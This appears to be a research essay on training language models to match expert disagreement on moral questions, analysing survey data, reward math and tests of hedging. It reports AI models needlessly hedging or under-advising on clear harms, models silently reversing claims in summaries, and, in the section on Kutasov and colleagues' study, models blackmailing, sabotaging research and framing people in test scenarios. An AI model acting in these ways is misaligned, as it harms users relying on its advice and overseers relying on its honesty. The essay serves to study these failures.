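The PhilPapers survey is the obvious source of real target shares. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports that 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited, or 23%, completed it. In six mainly English-speaking countries, the invitations went to regular faculty in philosophy departments with at least four members. Elsewhere they went to faculty who publish in English. Each respondent answered 40 main questions and received at least 10 of the other 60. The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

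| Question | More common answer | Less common answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first trimester, no special circumstances | Permissible, 81.7 | Impermissible, 13.1 | 5.4 |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75.1 | Permissible, 17.7 | 7.1 |
| Human genetic engineering | Permissible, 64.2 | Impermissible, 19.5 | 16.1 |
| Diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one | Divert, 63.4 | Don't divert, 13.3 | 23.4 |
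| Pushing a man off a footbridge to save five from a trolley | Don't push, 56.0 | Push, 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Eating meat in ordinary circumstances | Permissible, 48.0 | Impermissible, 44.9 | 9.9 |

Rows can add up to more than 100 because respondents could endorse more than one answer. The survey found even less agreement on moral theory. Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, got 37%. Deontology, which starts from duties, got 32%, and consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, got 31%.

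These are real disagreements among informed people, and a model that expressed doubt in line with them would be doing what the proposal intends. But PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists all 100 questions, and none is about whether slavery, torture for fun or genocide is wrong. The organisers had no reason to include such questions, since a survey of philosophers is more informative where philosophers differ. If a company took its moral questions only from this survey, however, no applied moral question would have a target above 82%, so the model would get plenty of practice at expressing doubt without ever learning to be nearly certain.

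Surveys of the public are a little better. The World Values Survey, for example, asks people in dozens of countries whether accepting a bribe or cheating on taxes can be justified. But for most settled questions, a company would have to write the items itself and put them to its panel. This is inexpensive because each item needs only a few answers. Some panelists may find the questions insulting and answer flippantly, so a note explaining their purpose would help.

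### Who counts as an expert

The results also depend on who is on the panel. In the same survey, about 45% of all respondents thought eating meat was wrong, compared with 49% of those who specialise in normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong. Bourget and Chalmers compare this with an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, in which 60% of ethicists and 45% of other philosophers rated eating meat negatively. A company could therefore defend a target share for "wrong" anywhere from 45% to 60%, depending on its choice of panel and wording. This is tolerable on a contested question, since the model would learn from any share in this range that informed people are divided.

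The choice of panel distorts the results more when a company recruits for balance. Suppose 1% of ethicists hold a fringe position. The company draws 90 panelists at random, then adds ten known defenders of that position so that every side is represented. Recorded support is now about 11%. A reporter who interviews one climate scientist and one sceptic makes the same mistake, but here it happens during data collection. The ten may still be useful for explaining their view, but their votes should count towards the target share only in proportion to their numbers in the profession.

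A panel can also be too uniform, which makes a contested question look settled. The best protection is to decide who qualifies before seeing any answers, based on training or publications instead of opinions. Bourget and Chalmers did roughly this, but their sample still depended on who chose to respond. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology (the study of knowledge) took part at about one and a half times the rate expected from their numbers, and women at about three quarters. Reweighting for specialism and gender lowered support for abortion from 79.0% to 77.7% and raised opposition to capital punishment from 73.9% to 75.4%, so these two imbalances matter little for moral questions. Bourget and Chalmers expect there are others they could not measure. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, and the survey drew no questions from non-Western traditions, so it can't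 show that informed people everywhere agree on something.

### Pooling countries and periods

If 95% of a panel in one country say yes to a question and 95% in another say no, the pooled share saying yes is 50%. A model trained on that figure would report an even split that exists in neither country. The pooled figure also depends on whether each country counts equally or in proportion to its population, and a user who sees only a percentage can't tell which.

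Averaging removes even more information. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) reduced the World Values Survey's answers on 19 moral issues in 55 countries to one mean for each issue in each country. On the survey's scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), a country split evenly between the two extremes has a mean of 5.5, and a country where everyone answers near the middle can have the same mean. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that averages can hide minority views.

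They also replaced "don't know" and missing answers with zero, saying this would keep non-responses from affecting the averages, but the zeros do change the averages. If 90% of a country choose 10 and the rest don't answer, the recorded mean is 9, so an act that everyone with an opinion fully accepts looks slightly doubtful. Leaving out missing answers and keeping the full spread for each country would avoid both problems.

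Pooling opinions from different periods is riskier on questions that people have since settled. Suppose 99% of current experts condemn a practice, and a company fills 15% of its dataset with expert opinions from a century when only 40% condemned it. The share of condemnation that the model is rewarded for matching drops to about 90%. The old opinions belong in answers about history, with their dates.

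Even two rounds of the same survey may not be directly comparable. The main PhilPapers results from 2009 included people who skipped a question, while those from 2020 left them out. Including them would lower the 2020 figure for abortion from 81.7% to 77.7%. To compare the two years, Bourget and Chalmers therefore used matched departments and the same counting rule. On that basis, the lead of those who would divert the trolley over those who would not shrank by about six points in eleven years. Real changes of opinion can be this small, so a four-point drop caused only by the counting rule could easily be mistaken for one.

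### A share of opinion is not a probability of being right

Even if a company removed all these errors and knew exactly how informed people divide, the target share wouldn't measure how likely the majority is to be right.

Take ten judges who split 9 to 1 on a yes-or-no question. Assume that yes and no were equally likely beforehand, that each judge is right 70% of the time, and that they reach their views independently. Each "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 0.7/0.3, and each "no" divides them by the same amount. One "yes" cancels the single "no", which leaves eight, so the odds are

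(0.7/0.3)⁸ ≈ 879 to 1,

or a probability of 99.9%. Now suppose the nine all took their view from the same teacher, who is also right 70% of the time. They count as one judge, the dissenter counts as another, and the probability is 50%. The share is 90% in both cases.

The result depends just as much on how accurate the judges are. If each is right only 51% of the time and they vote independently, a nine-to-one majority has a 58% chance of being right. If each is right 40% of the time, perhaps because they share the prejudices of their era, the majority is almost certainly wrong.

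The formula depends only on the difference in votes. A split of 54 to 46 among 100 judges again gives a margin of eight, so it also implies a 99.9% chance that the majority is right. Hardly anyone would accept that figure for a question that divides philosophers almost evenly. The assumptions are probably at fault, since 100 independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would very rarely split so closely. Real experts read the same books and train in the same departments, and when they divide this evenly, the cause is probably some shared influence or a difficulty they all face.

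For a factual question, one could estimate the judges' reliability from their record. Nobody has such a record for moral judges, because compiling one would require knowing the correct moral answers. Bourget and Chalmers say that surveys would offer some guidance to the truth if philosophy tended to converge on it, but that it isn't clear whether it does, so they don't claim that their survey offers any. About a quarter of their respondents accept or lean towards moral anti-realism, the family of views that denies there are moral facts independent of what people think or feel. On some of those views, "the probability that eating meat is wrong" has no clear meaning.

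Matching the panel also does not show that a model reasons well. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare predicting people's moral verdicts with predicting their answers to mathematics questions. A system that predicted those answers perfectly would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and its success would not make it good at mathematics.

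A target share can accurately describe how a particular group of people divides. A model could tell a user that about 45% of the philosophers who answered a 2020 survey thought eating meat was wrong in ordinary circumstances. This gives the group, the date and the question, and anyone can check it. The survey doesn't support the separate claim "I am 45% sure that eating meat is wrong", although whether a person or a model should defer to divided experts is a further question. The two kinds of claim also differ when agreement is high. If 98 of 100 panelists say slavery was wrong, a model can accurately report that count. But if the model says it is 98% sure, it is allowing a one in fifty chance that slavery was not wrong, and perhaps none of the 98 would agree with that.

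## How hedging spreads from contested questions to settled ones

Even if a company avoids these errors and every target share in its data is accurate, its model can still learn to hedge about slavery, because training rewards it only on the questions the company asks. If nearly all of those questions divide the panel, a model can earn almost full reward with the rule "this is a moral question, so state moderate confidence". The rule fails on settled questions, but training includes very few of them.

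### Why moral datasets contain so many dilemmas

People who build moral datasets usually look for hard cases. For example, the 1,000 scenarios in *MOREBENCH* (2025), which Zhang and colleagues used for training, describe morally ambiguous situations, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. Some come from existing collections of everyday dilemmas and of dilemmas for AI agents, and the researchers also generated longer versions with extra factors to make the choice harder. Others come from the ethics literature, debating competitions and case studies. The researchers sensibly filtered out scenarios that contained discrimination or other undesirable content, but this probably removed settled questions in particular, since many of the clearest wrongs involve discrimination or cruelty.

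Hard cases are the right choice for a test, because a question that every model answers well can't separate good models from bad ones. The researchers also checked that their scoring doesn't favour either side of a dilemma. For 30 scenarios, one group of experts wrote strong arguments for one conclusion and another group did the same for the opposite one. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55. Scoring both sides equally is fair on a dilemma, but it would be a serious fault on a settled question, since a skilful defence of slavery would score as well as a condemnation.

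About 39% of the scoring criteria in *MOREBENCH* concern identifying the relevant considerations, and only 16% concern helping the user reach a decision. But it doesn't simply reward evasion, since the researchers count it as a weakness that two Claude models often proposed a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. The difficulty for disagreement-matched confidence is the choice of questions, because if a company sent these scenarios to a panel, most of the target shares would presumably fall well short of 100%.

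Some training sets are filtered even more strictly. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) used a model to extract moral conflicts from four nineteenth-century novels. A logic program then checked whether a character could fulfil each of two duties alone but not both together. The program accepted 156 of the 185 candidates.

A conflict of duties isn't always a contested question. If saving a drowning child means breaking a promise to return a book by noon, nobody doubts what to do. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't express one duty outweighing another. A collection of dilemmas may therefore include some settled questions, which a company could find by asking its panel about every item.

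### What one confidence for every question costs

How strongly the reward discourages blanket hedging depends on the mix of questions. Let w be the share of settled questions in training, p_s their target share and p_c the target share of the contested ones. Suppose the model states the same confidence q for every question. Compared with a model that states each target exactly, its average Brier score is worse by

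w(p_s − q)² + (1 − w)(p_c − q)².

The best single confidence is the average target, q = wp_s + (1 − w)p_c. It falls short of the settled target by (1 − w)(p_s − p_c) and overshoots the contested target by w(p_s − p_c). Putting these into the formula gives

w(1 − w)²(p_s − p_c)² + (1 − w)w²(p_s − p_c)² = w(1 − w)(p_s − p_c)².

The table uses the earlier invented panels, with p_s = 0.98 for slavery and p_c = 0.55 for eating meat.

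| Share of settled questions, w | Best single confidence | Average loss per question | Loss on each settled question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.765 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.593 | 0.017 | 0.150 |
| 0.01 | 0.554 | 0.002 | 0.181 |

As settled questions become rarer, the model's answer about slavery gets worse, with confidence falling from 76.5% to about 55%, but the average penalty for it shrinks by a factor of 25. At w = 0.01, the model would gain more by correcting a five-point error on all the contested questions, which would reduce the penalty by about 0.0025 per question, than by learning that slavery is different. With no settled questions, the penalty is zero. The logarithmic score doesn't solve this, because its average losses for the same three mixes shrink slightly faster, from 0.152 to 0.047 to 0.005.

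Squaring the error also weakens the incentive to correct it as it shrinks. Suppose that at w = 0.1 the model moves each stated confidence halfway from 0.593 to the correct target. That removes three quarters of the loss, leaving about 0.004 per question, but the model still gives only 79% confidence that slavery was wrong.

The calculation shows a weak incentive, but it doesn't show that the model will hedge. A model that separates the two kinds of question always scores at least as well as one that doesn't, and most models start with some relevant knowledge. Russo and colleagues found that models came close to human verdicts where people nearly all agreed, so a model may well enter training with the right answer on slavery and no incentive to change it.

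Training can weaken a distinction the model already makes between contested and settled questions. On a contested question, a model that starts out too certain earns more reward by becoming less certain. This adjustment changes parameters that the model also uses for other questions, so its confidence that slavery is wrong may fall too unless training on settled questions pushes it back up. If training uses random batches of 64 questions and 1% of all questions are settled, about 53% of batches contain no settled questions, compared with about 0.1% of batches if 10% are settled.

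Developers often penalize a model for moving away from the starting model, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did. This would help preserve certainty about slavery, but only indirectly, because the penalty compares the trained model's replies to the training questions with the starting model's. If none of those questions is about slavery, the penalty doesn't cover a change in the model's answer about it.

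### Adding settled questions, or counting them more

The factor w(1 − w) is largest at w = 0.5, so an even mix gives the strongest incentive to tell the two kinds of question apart. A company can get much of that incentive with fewer settled questions. If it starts with 1,000 contested questions, adding 111 settled ones brings w to 0.1 and gives 36% of the maximum incentive. Adding 250 brings w to 0.2 and gives 64%, while an even mix takes 1,000. The first few hundred settled questions therefore add much more incentive per question than the rest, and a few panelists can answer each of them.

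A company could also keep its questions and multiply the reward on the settled ones by a factor k. Their effective share becomes

kw/(kw + 1 − w).

With w = 0.01, a factor of 99 makes the effective share one half and raises the loss from uniform confidence to 0.046.

Writing more settled questions is a better use of money than heavily reweighting the few that exist, though reweighting looks cheaper. If ten settled questions in a set of 1,000 carried half the weight, an error in one settled target would count 99 times as much as an error in a contested one. A standard formula for weighted samples divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. By that formula, the 1,000 questions would be worth only about 40 equally weighted ones for estimating an average. The model might also memorise the ten answers without learning anything about settled questions in general. Modest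 reweighting can make up any shortfall that remains after more questions are written.

Both methods can make the model worse on contested questions. If the company's training budget is fixed, the model gets less practice at telling a 55 to 45 split from a 70 to 30 one. If the model still fails to separate slavery from meat, an even mix of settled and contested questions pulls its confidence on both towards 0.765. Its answer about meat is then too confident by 21.5 points, a step back towards the dogmatic verdicts the proposal was supposed to correct. Too many settled questions would make it even more overconfident about meat. At w = 0.99, the best single confidence is about 0.976, and the average loss from using it for every question is again only 0.002.

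The added questions also have to resemble the contested ones. The scenarios in *MOREBENCH* average 195 words, while "Was slavery wrong?" has three. A model trained on both could earn nearly full reward by learning to be certain about short questions and doubtful about long stories. It would then hedge when a user describes, over several paragraphs, an employer who confiscates workers' passports and refuses to let them leave. Some settled questions should therefore be long, personal and full of irrelevant detail, and some contested ones should be short.

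### Evidence on whether the habit would spread

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on the share of people who take each side of moral questions and then tested whether it hedges on settled ones. The mechanism described here is therefore an inference from the calculation above and experiments with other kinds of training.

Jo's experiments, in which one model became less certain about general knowledge and another more certain, did not test settled moral questions.

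De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model on moral dilemmas and tested it on easy moral cases, though they did not reward it for matching moral disagreement. The model, Google's Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then compared the arguments in pairs, and the reward favoured those it judged better. The model called 5 of 587 low-ambiguity scenarios irresolvable before training and 3 after. Adding four worked examples to the untrained model's prompt raised its count from 5 to 32. On 1,391 everyday requests for advice, the share of indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2% after training. A larger judge model that took no part in training also found a drop, of about 11 percentage points.

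Training on dilemmas, then, is not enough to make a model hedge. The reward in this experiment favoured forceful words such as "must" and "should", and the model became more direct. It learned this directness on conflicts from old novels, but it was also more direct when answering ordinary requests for advice. A reward for moderate confidence might make hedging spread in the same way. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one small model with a single run of each training set-up. The count of 3 also covers only answers that called a case irresolvable, which is an extreme form of hedging, so it would miss correct verdicts with needless caveats.

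Evidence from larger models is mixed on how far moral training generalizes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the misconduct rate from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, it fell to about 3%. But training on examples similar to the test scenarios did not reduce misconduct in separate audits.

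Training worked better with a very different dataset of conversations in which a user faces an ethically ambiguous situation and the model gives advice. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1%, which had taken some 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The dataset also gave the best result on a broader audit. Training on dilemmas can therefore change a model's behaviour in very different situations.

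Kutasov and colleagues print a sample of reasoning in which a model calls its plan to blackmail an engineer "an ethical gray area" before carrying it out. In a sample from after the advice training, the model rejects blackmail as unethical and concludes that complying with its own shutdown is "clearly right". These are two selected examples, and the study did not measure hedging, but they illustrate how training on ambiguous cases could make a model firmer about a clear one.

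Each reply in the advice conversations gave reasons, and a model had rewritten it to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the data worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. A reward for matching target shares of 0.55 on meat and 0.98 on slavery gives the model two numbers but no reason for the difference, so the model is less likely to learn a distinction it can apply to new questions.

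*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists predicting how training will shape a model's alignment as one reason Anthropic needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The test-like training in *Teaching Claude Why* had a limited effect, so a model might learn to hedge about meat without also hedging about slavery. But the situations where that training didn't work were very unlike the ones it covered, while questions about meat and slavery are both moral questions that users type into a chat window, often in nearly the same words.

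Alignment training can also affect a task unrelated to moral advice. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the model agreed with and the other made the opposite claim. A faithful summary reports the document's claim either way. After an early stage of training in which Tulu-3 70B, an open model, imitated good replies, its faithfulness was 4.2 percentage points lower on claims it disagreed with than on claims it agreed with. After direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the gap was 31.2 points.

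Most of these summaries failed by reversing the claim rather than hedging it. On documents about safety and social bias, the share of summaries that silently reported the opposite of the document rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while the share that weakened the claim rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Weakening was the main failure only when Zahraei and colleagues used 328 real posts containing health misinformation, where silent reversals almost disappeared. They suggest that models reverse claims in informal posts less often because those posts state them less forcefully.

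The gap was close to zero on the subjective documents, which covered moral, political and unresolved scientific matters, so a sensitive subject alone did not trigger the effect. It appeared where the model already held a firm belief, and it was the opposite of false balance because the models suppressed claims they rejected. This is some evidence against the idea that models respond only to the kind of question they are asked. But the training in this study never rewarded doubt, so the study can't show what such a reward would do.

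In one case, a developer trained a model on a real uncertainty and got more hedging than it wanted, but on the same subject. Anthropic's constitution treats whether Claude has experiences as an open question. *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?*, a forum post, quotes the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic wrote that the model's hedging about its own experience "does appear excessive". Anthropic used a method that estimates which training examples most influenced a reply, and often found examples about uncertainty over model consciousness. The post also asserts that excessive hedging appears in unrelated conversations, but offers no data.

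Together, these results make it plausible that hedging would spread from questions about meat to questions about slavery, mainly because the two are so alike and because manner of speaking carried over in the one experiment that trained on dilemmas and tested on easier cases. They don't show how much hedging would spread, or that it would persist if training included a moderate number of settled questions.

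If training on one kind of moral question carries over only to very similar ones, adding settled questions to the training data will also have a limited effect. A company that adds 250 questions about slavery, torture and genocide may get a model that is certain about famous atrocities but still hedges about a landlord who secretly films tenants. Kutasov and colleagues saw faster improvement on their tests when they added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to some training conversations, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful. Varying the subject, length and setting of settled questions is therefore likely to help more than adding many versions of the same one.

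## How doubt is worded, and what tests of current models show

Even if training goes well and a model puts 98% on "slavery was wrong", its answer can fail to convey that figure, because someone who asks about slavery usually gets a few sentences rather than a number. The model may introduce the 2% dissent with "some argue", and may even give it a paragraph as long as the majority's.

### From a number to a phrase

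Turning a model's numerical confidence into a phrase can work well. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to hedge in proportion to their confidence. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, uses factual questions, such as who directed a film. The model answers each question ten times, and its confidence in an answer is the share of its other answers that don't contradict it. A fixed scale, drawing on research into what people mean by words like "likely", turns that share into a phrase. A second model works the phrase into the answer, and the first model then trains on the results.

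The table applies this scale to shares of opinion. The slavery figures are invented, and the others come from the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers.

| Share | Phrase | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | Certain | Slavery was wrong (98%) |
| Over 80%, up to 90% | Very likely | First-trimester abortion is permissible (81.7%) |
| Over 70%, up to 80% | Quite likely | Capital punishment is impermissible (75.1%) |
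| Over 55%, up to 70% | Likely | It is wrong to push the man off the footbridge (56.0%) |
| Over 40%, up to 55% | Possible | Eating meat is permissible (48.0%); eating meat is wrong (44.9%) |
| Over 30%, up to 40% | Somewhat doubtful | Virtue ethics is correct (37%) |
| Over 20%, up to 30% | Unlikely | It is right to push the man off the footbridge (22.0%) |
| Over 10%, up to 20% | Almost impossible | Capital punishment is permissible (17.7%) |
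| Up to 10% | Impossible | Slavery was acceptable (2%) |

Used this way, the scale leaves little room for false balance. It labels the defence of slavery "impossible" and both sides of the meat question "possible". But it understates the support for mid-sized minority views. More than one philosopher in six thinks capital punishment is permissible, yet the scale labels that view "almost impossible". The phrase suits a film credit that has an 18% chance of being right, but the share of philosophers who hold a view isn't the chance that the view is right. A company that wants its model to report a panel's views would do better with phrases about people, such as "nearly all philosophers" or "about one in six".

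In this method, confidence measures how consistently a model gives the same answer. A model that called eating meat wrong in all ten answers would learn to write "it is certain", even though philosophers are almost evenly split. To express disagreement between people, a company would also have to base confidence on the share of the panel that holds a view, instead of on the model's consistency.

Training made the wording match the model's confidence more closely. Eikema and colleagues scored this match on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Before training, the open model OLMo2 13B scored 0.52, or 0.58 when asked to express its uncertainty. After training on 5,654 questions, it scored 0.78, and it did nearly as well on two sets of factual questions it had not trained on. The training also reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

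Even without such training, hedges can carry some information. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) grouped factual answers by the hedge the model used. A Qwen model's answers were right 80% of the time with wording like "certainly", 42% with wording like "likely" and 28% with wording like "possibly". The order is correct, but "likely" should mean more than 42%. The larger problem is that 67% of the Qwen model's answers contained no hedge word.

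### From a phrase to a paragraph

"Some argue" is true whether two panelists in 100 hold a view or 45 do, and "most people think" is true whether the share is 55% or 98%. A model that uses these phrases says nothing false, but it discards the number of people who hold the view.

The space given to each view can mislead in the same way. If space matched support, a view held by 2% of people would get four words of a 200-word answer, but a 60-word paragraph gives it 30%. A model needn't allot words in proportion to support, because an unfamiliar view can take longer to explain than a familiar one. But if it gives two views equally long paragraphs and doesn't mention how many people hold each, the reader can't tell a 98 to 2 split from a 55 to 45 one.

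The score that Eikema and colleagues used would not detect this. It breaks an answer into claims, compares how certain each one sounds with the model's confidence in it, and averages the gaps. Suppose an answer says that slavery was certainly wrong and then makes four accurate statements about what its defenders believed. If the model is confident in all five claims and states them firmly, the answer gets a perfect score. The extra statements can even hide an overly hedged verdict. If the model is 98% confident that slavery was wrong but writes only that it was "possibly" wrong, which sounds like about 50%, the gap is 0.48. Averaging in four historical claims with no gap brings this below 0.1, so the answer scores about 0.9.

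The same answer should be worded differently depending on how much support it has. Suppose a parent asks whether it was wrong to read their teenage daughter's diary. Of 100 panelists, 98 say yes if the parent was merely curious, and 55 say yes if the parent feared the daughter was taking drugs.

| Case | Answer |
|---|---|
| Curiosity, 98% say it was wrong | Yes, it was wrong. She wrote the diary for herself, and curiosity doesn't justify reading it. I'd tell her and apologise. |
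| Fear of drugs, 55% say it was wrong | I lean slightly towards yes, but people who have thought about this split almost evenly. She wrote the diary for herself, and you could have asked her first. On the other side, parents have to act on real signs of danger, so a lot depends on what you had noticed. |
| Curiosity, worded as if support were 55% | Most people would say it was wrong, because she wrote the diary for herself. But some argue that parents have a right to know what is going on in their children's lives, and that a diary left in a shared home is not fully private. A lot depends on your family's values. |

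No sentence in the third answer is clearly false, but the case for reading the diary takes more than twice as many words as the case against. The case for reading it also rests on the rights of parents in general, which hardly apply to a parent who was only curious. The last sentence treats a settled question as a matter of family preference. The second answer also discusses both sides, but there the discussion helps because the parent learns what the verdict depends on.

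### Graders that reward caveats

A grader can push a model towards the third kind of answer without changing its confidence. Suppose a company uses the Brier score for the stated number and adds 0.05 to the reward whenever the answer mentions an opposing view. On slavery, the model can state 98%, add a sentence giving the defenders' view, and get the bonus without losing any of the reward for its stated number. Even if the extra sentence lowered its stated confidence to 80%, it would lose only 0.18², or about 0.03, which is less than the bonus. The bonus is the same for a question about eating meat, so it gives the model no reason to treat the two questions differently.

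A grader that counts viewpoints would do more harm. It might award a point for each distinct position, up to three. A model could easily earn all three points on eating meat, because informed people variously hold that it is wrong, that it is fine, and that it depends on how the animal lived. But they hold only one position on whether slavery was wrong, so the model could earn the other two points only by presenting fringe positions.

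A company could create such a grader with good intentions by writing its instructions for dilemmas, where an answer that leaves out the other side is worse, and then applying them to every moral question. The judge in Lu and colleagues' system had a mild version of this problem, since part of its score rewarded finding sources of disagreement even when all the annotators agreed. A separate grading list for each question, like the ones experts wrote for *MOREBENCH*, can avoid the problem, because a list for slavery needn't require the case in its defence. Training can also remove hedges, but a grader that penalised every caveat would also fail to distinguish questions about slavery from questions about eating meat.

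### What the measuring tools miss

The simplest way to measure hedging is to count words such as "might" and "perhaps". Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, include such a count in a system where one AI model searches for patterns in another's behaviour. They say their hedging tests cover both settled and controversial topics, but the one task they spell out tests only for overconfidence on disputed claims, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation. It flags a topic if significantly more than a third of the answers contain no hedge word, so a model that hedged every answer on every topic would pass.

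Counting hedge words also misses most false balance. "Critics point to the cruelty of slavery, while defenders point to its economic role" is falsely balanced but contains none of the usual hedge words. A count would flag the "perhaps" in "Slavery was perhaps the worst crime of its age," even though that sentence is not evasive.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, had nine models grade answers to political prompts on a scale from 1 (most direct) to 5 (most hedging). These answers have no correct grade, and the scale doesn't record whether the question called for hedging. Answers about slavery and euthanasia could both get a 5, though that much hedging would be a serious fault in the first and possibly appropriate in the second.

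The grades also shifted under pressure. *Jagged Judges* counted a grade on a five-point scale as changed if it moved by at least two points. On the hedging scale, 11% of grades changed when the researchers presented a scripted counterargument, 32% when they falsely claimed that other reviewers disagreed, and 72% when another model argued with the judge over several turns. The researchers had picked borderline items, which tends to raise such figures. These results are less relevant to training, where a grader normally gives one verdict and hears no objection, than the study's tests of changes that carried no new information, such as adding a random string of characters to the instructions. Those changes moved only 2% to 9% of verdicts across all the study's tasks, depending on the judge, which is enough to add noise to a reward but not enough to make it useless.

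A single scale can also combine behaviours that need different remedies. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) scores where a reply on abortion ends up, with 5 as the midpoint. A reply gets a 5 if it presents both sides evenly, offers only sympathy, asks a question, gives neutral information or declines to take a side. The score therefore can't distinguish the first, which could be false balance, from the last, which could be an open refusal. The instructions do handle emphasis well, because an argument that begins with "some would say" still counts as taking a side if the reply clearly gives that side more weight.

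Tests can also miss problems because of the questions they use. DebateQA contains only debatable questions, so it can't detect a model that treats every question as debatable. Other tests present an issue to a model twice, once from each side, and check whether it expresses the same values both times. A model that stays neutral both times counts as consistent on abortion, where its developer may want neutrality, but it would also count as consistent if it were neutral on slavery.

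Finally, a model used as a judge can misclassify a hedged answer as one that takes a position. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, had two people classify 198 answers to ethical dilemmas as supporting an action, opposing it, calling it permissible but not required, expressing uncertainty or refusing to answer. GPT-4o-mini, given the same task, agreed with the final human labels 81% of the time, but it never used the categories for uncertainty and refusal, although 23 answers had one of those two human labels. A newer judge, GPT-5-mini, classified every answer as support or opposition. A study that relied on either judge would report no uncertain answers, even if the model had given many.

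The answer format caused a similar error, because the models had to agree or disagree with a proposal before explaining themselves. Elkins and Chun found that 39 of the 102 responses that looked like endorsements from that first choice were not endorsements. By human label, 25 of the 39 opposed the action and 13 were uncertain or refusals. Forced choices therefore tend to make models look more committed than they are, while free-text tests leave more room for hedging.

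### Everyday advice

The best evidence of excessive hedging comes from free text. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) collected 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice and compared the highest-voted suitable comment on each with advice from four models. The study used word lists to measure, among other things, how far the advice leaned towards leaving the relationship, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also looked separately at 153 posts on which at least 70% of the human comments favoured leaving. Many of these posts described controlling behaviour, infidelity or threats to someone's safety.

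| Source of advice | Leaning towards leaving, all posts | Leaning towards leaving, 153 high-consensus posts | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top human comment | 0.58 | 0.87 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 | 54% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 40% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 | 68% |

On average, the models leaned towards leaving about half as strongly as the top comments did on the high-consensus posts. The gap grew with agreement, from 0.17 when at least half of the comments favoured leaving to 0.34 when at least 80% did. Van Nuenen concludes that the models hold back directive advice however clear the situation is.

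The study's figures support a weaker conclusion, that the models are generally reluctant to recommend leaving, not that they ignore how clear a case is. The last column of the table, calculated from those figures, shows that the models became more willing to recommend leaving when the case was clearer, and that three of the four increased more in relative terms than the human comments did. The absolute gap still widened because the models started from a much lower level. The selection of posts also contributed to the gap. A post qualified because most commenters favoured leaving, so the top comment was very likely to favour it too, but the selection had no such effect on the models' answers.

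Failure to recognise harm explains only part of the reluctance. On 891 posts, all four models labelled the problem harmful when asked. Their advice on these posts still averaged 0.39 on the leaving scale, compared with 0.64 for the human comments and 0.28 for the models' advice on posts where none of them labelled the problem harmful. They also used nine times as much hedging language as the human commenters. When van Nuenen asked the models to reply to 500 posts as a forum member would, the gap with humans shrank by 48% for hedging and 38% for recommending leaving. Much of the caution therefore seems to be a default style that an instruction can change.

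The forum is a demanding standard of comparison because its users reward blunt advice. They are not a panel of informed people, and van Nuenen treats their answers as a baseline rather than as correct. Whether to leave a partner is also a practical question, and the model has to answer it from one side's account. A model could be confident that a man's behaviour is wrong and still uncertain whether his wife should leave this week, since she may need money and somewhere safe to go first.

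But some of the replies also hedge on the moral question. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behaviour and advised her to plan her exit. GPT-4.1-nano described "a really challenging dynamic" and suggested an open conversation and couples counselling. It could have recommended a careful approach and still said that no husband should treat his wife this way. Across the forum, human commenters almost never urged people to see their partner's side. GPT-4.1-nano did so about ten times as often, and Ministral about 32 times as often. That may be good advice after an ordinary quarrel, but when a partner is controlling, it adds an opposing view that the case doesn't support.

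The models differed widely. When a woman posted that her boyfriend expected her to cook, clean and commute 70 miles to his flat, DeepSeek told her to "RUN", while GPT-4.1-nano wrote seven numbered subsections and invited her to reconsider the relationship. Van Nuenen chose all four models for their low cost, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones.

### Tests in which models take sides

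If models hedged whenever a question sounded moral, they should also hedge on controversial issues. Several tests found the opposite.

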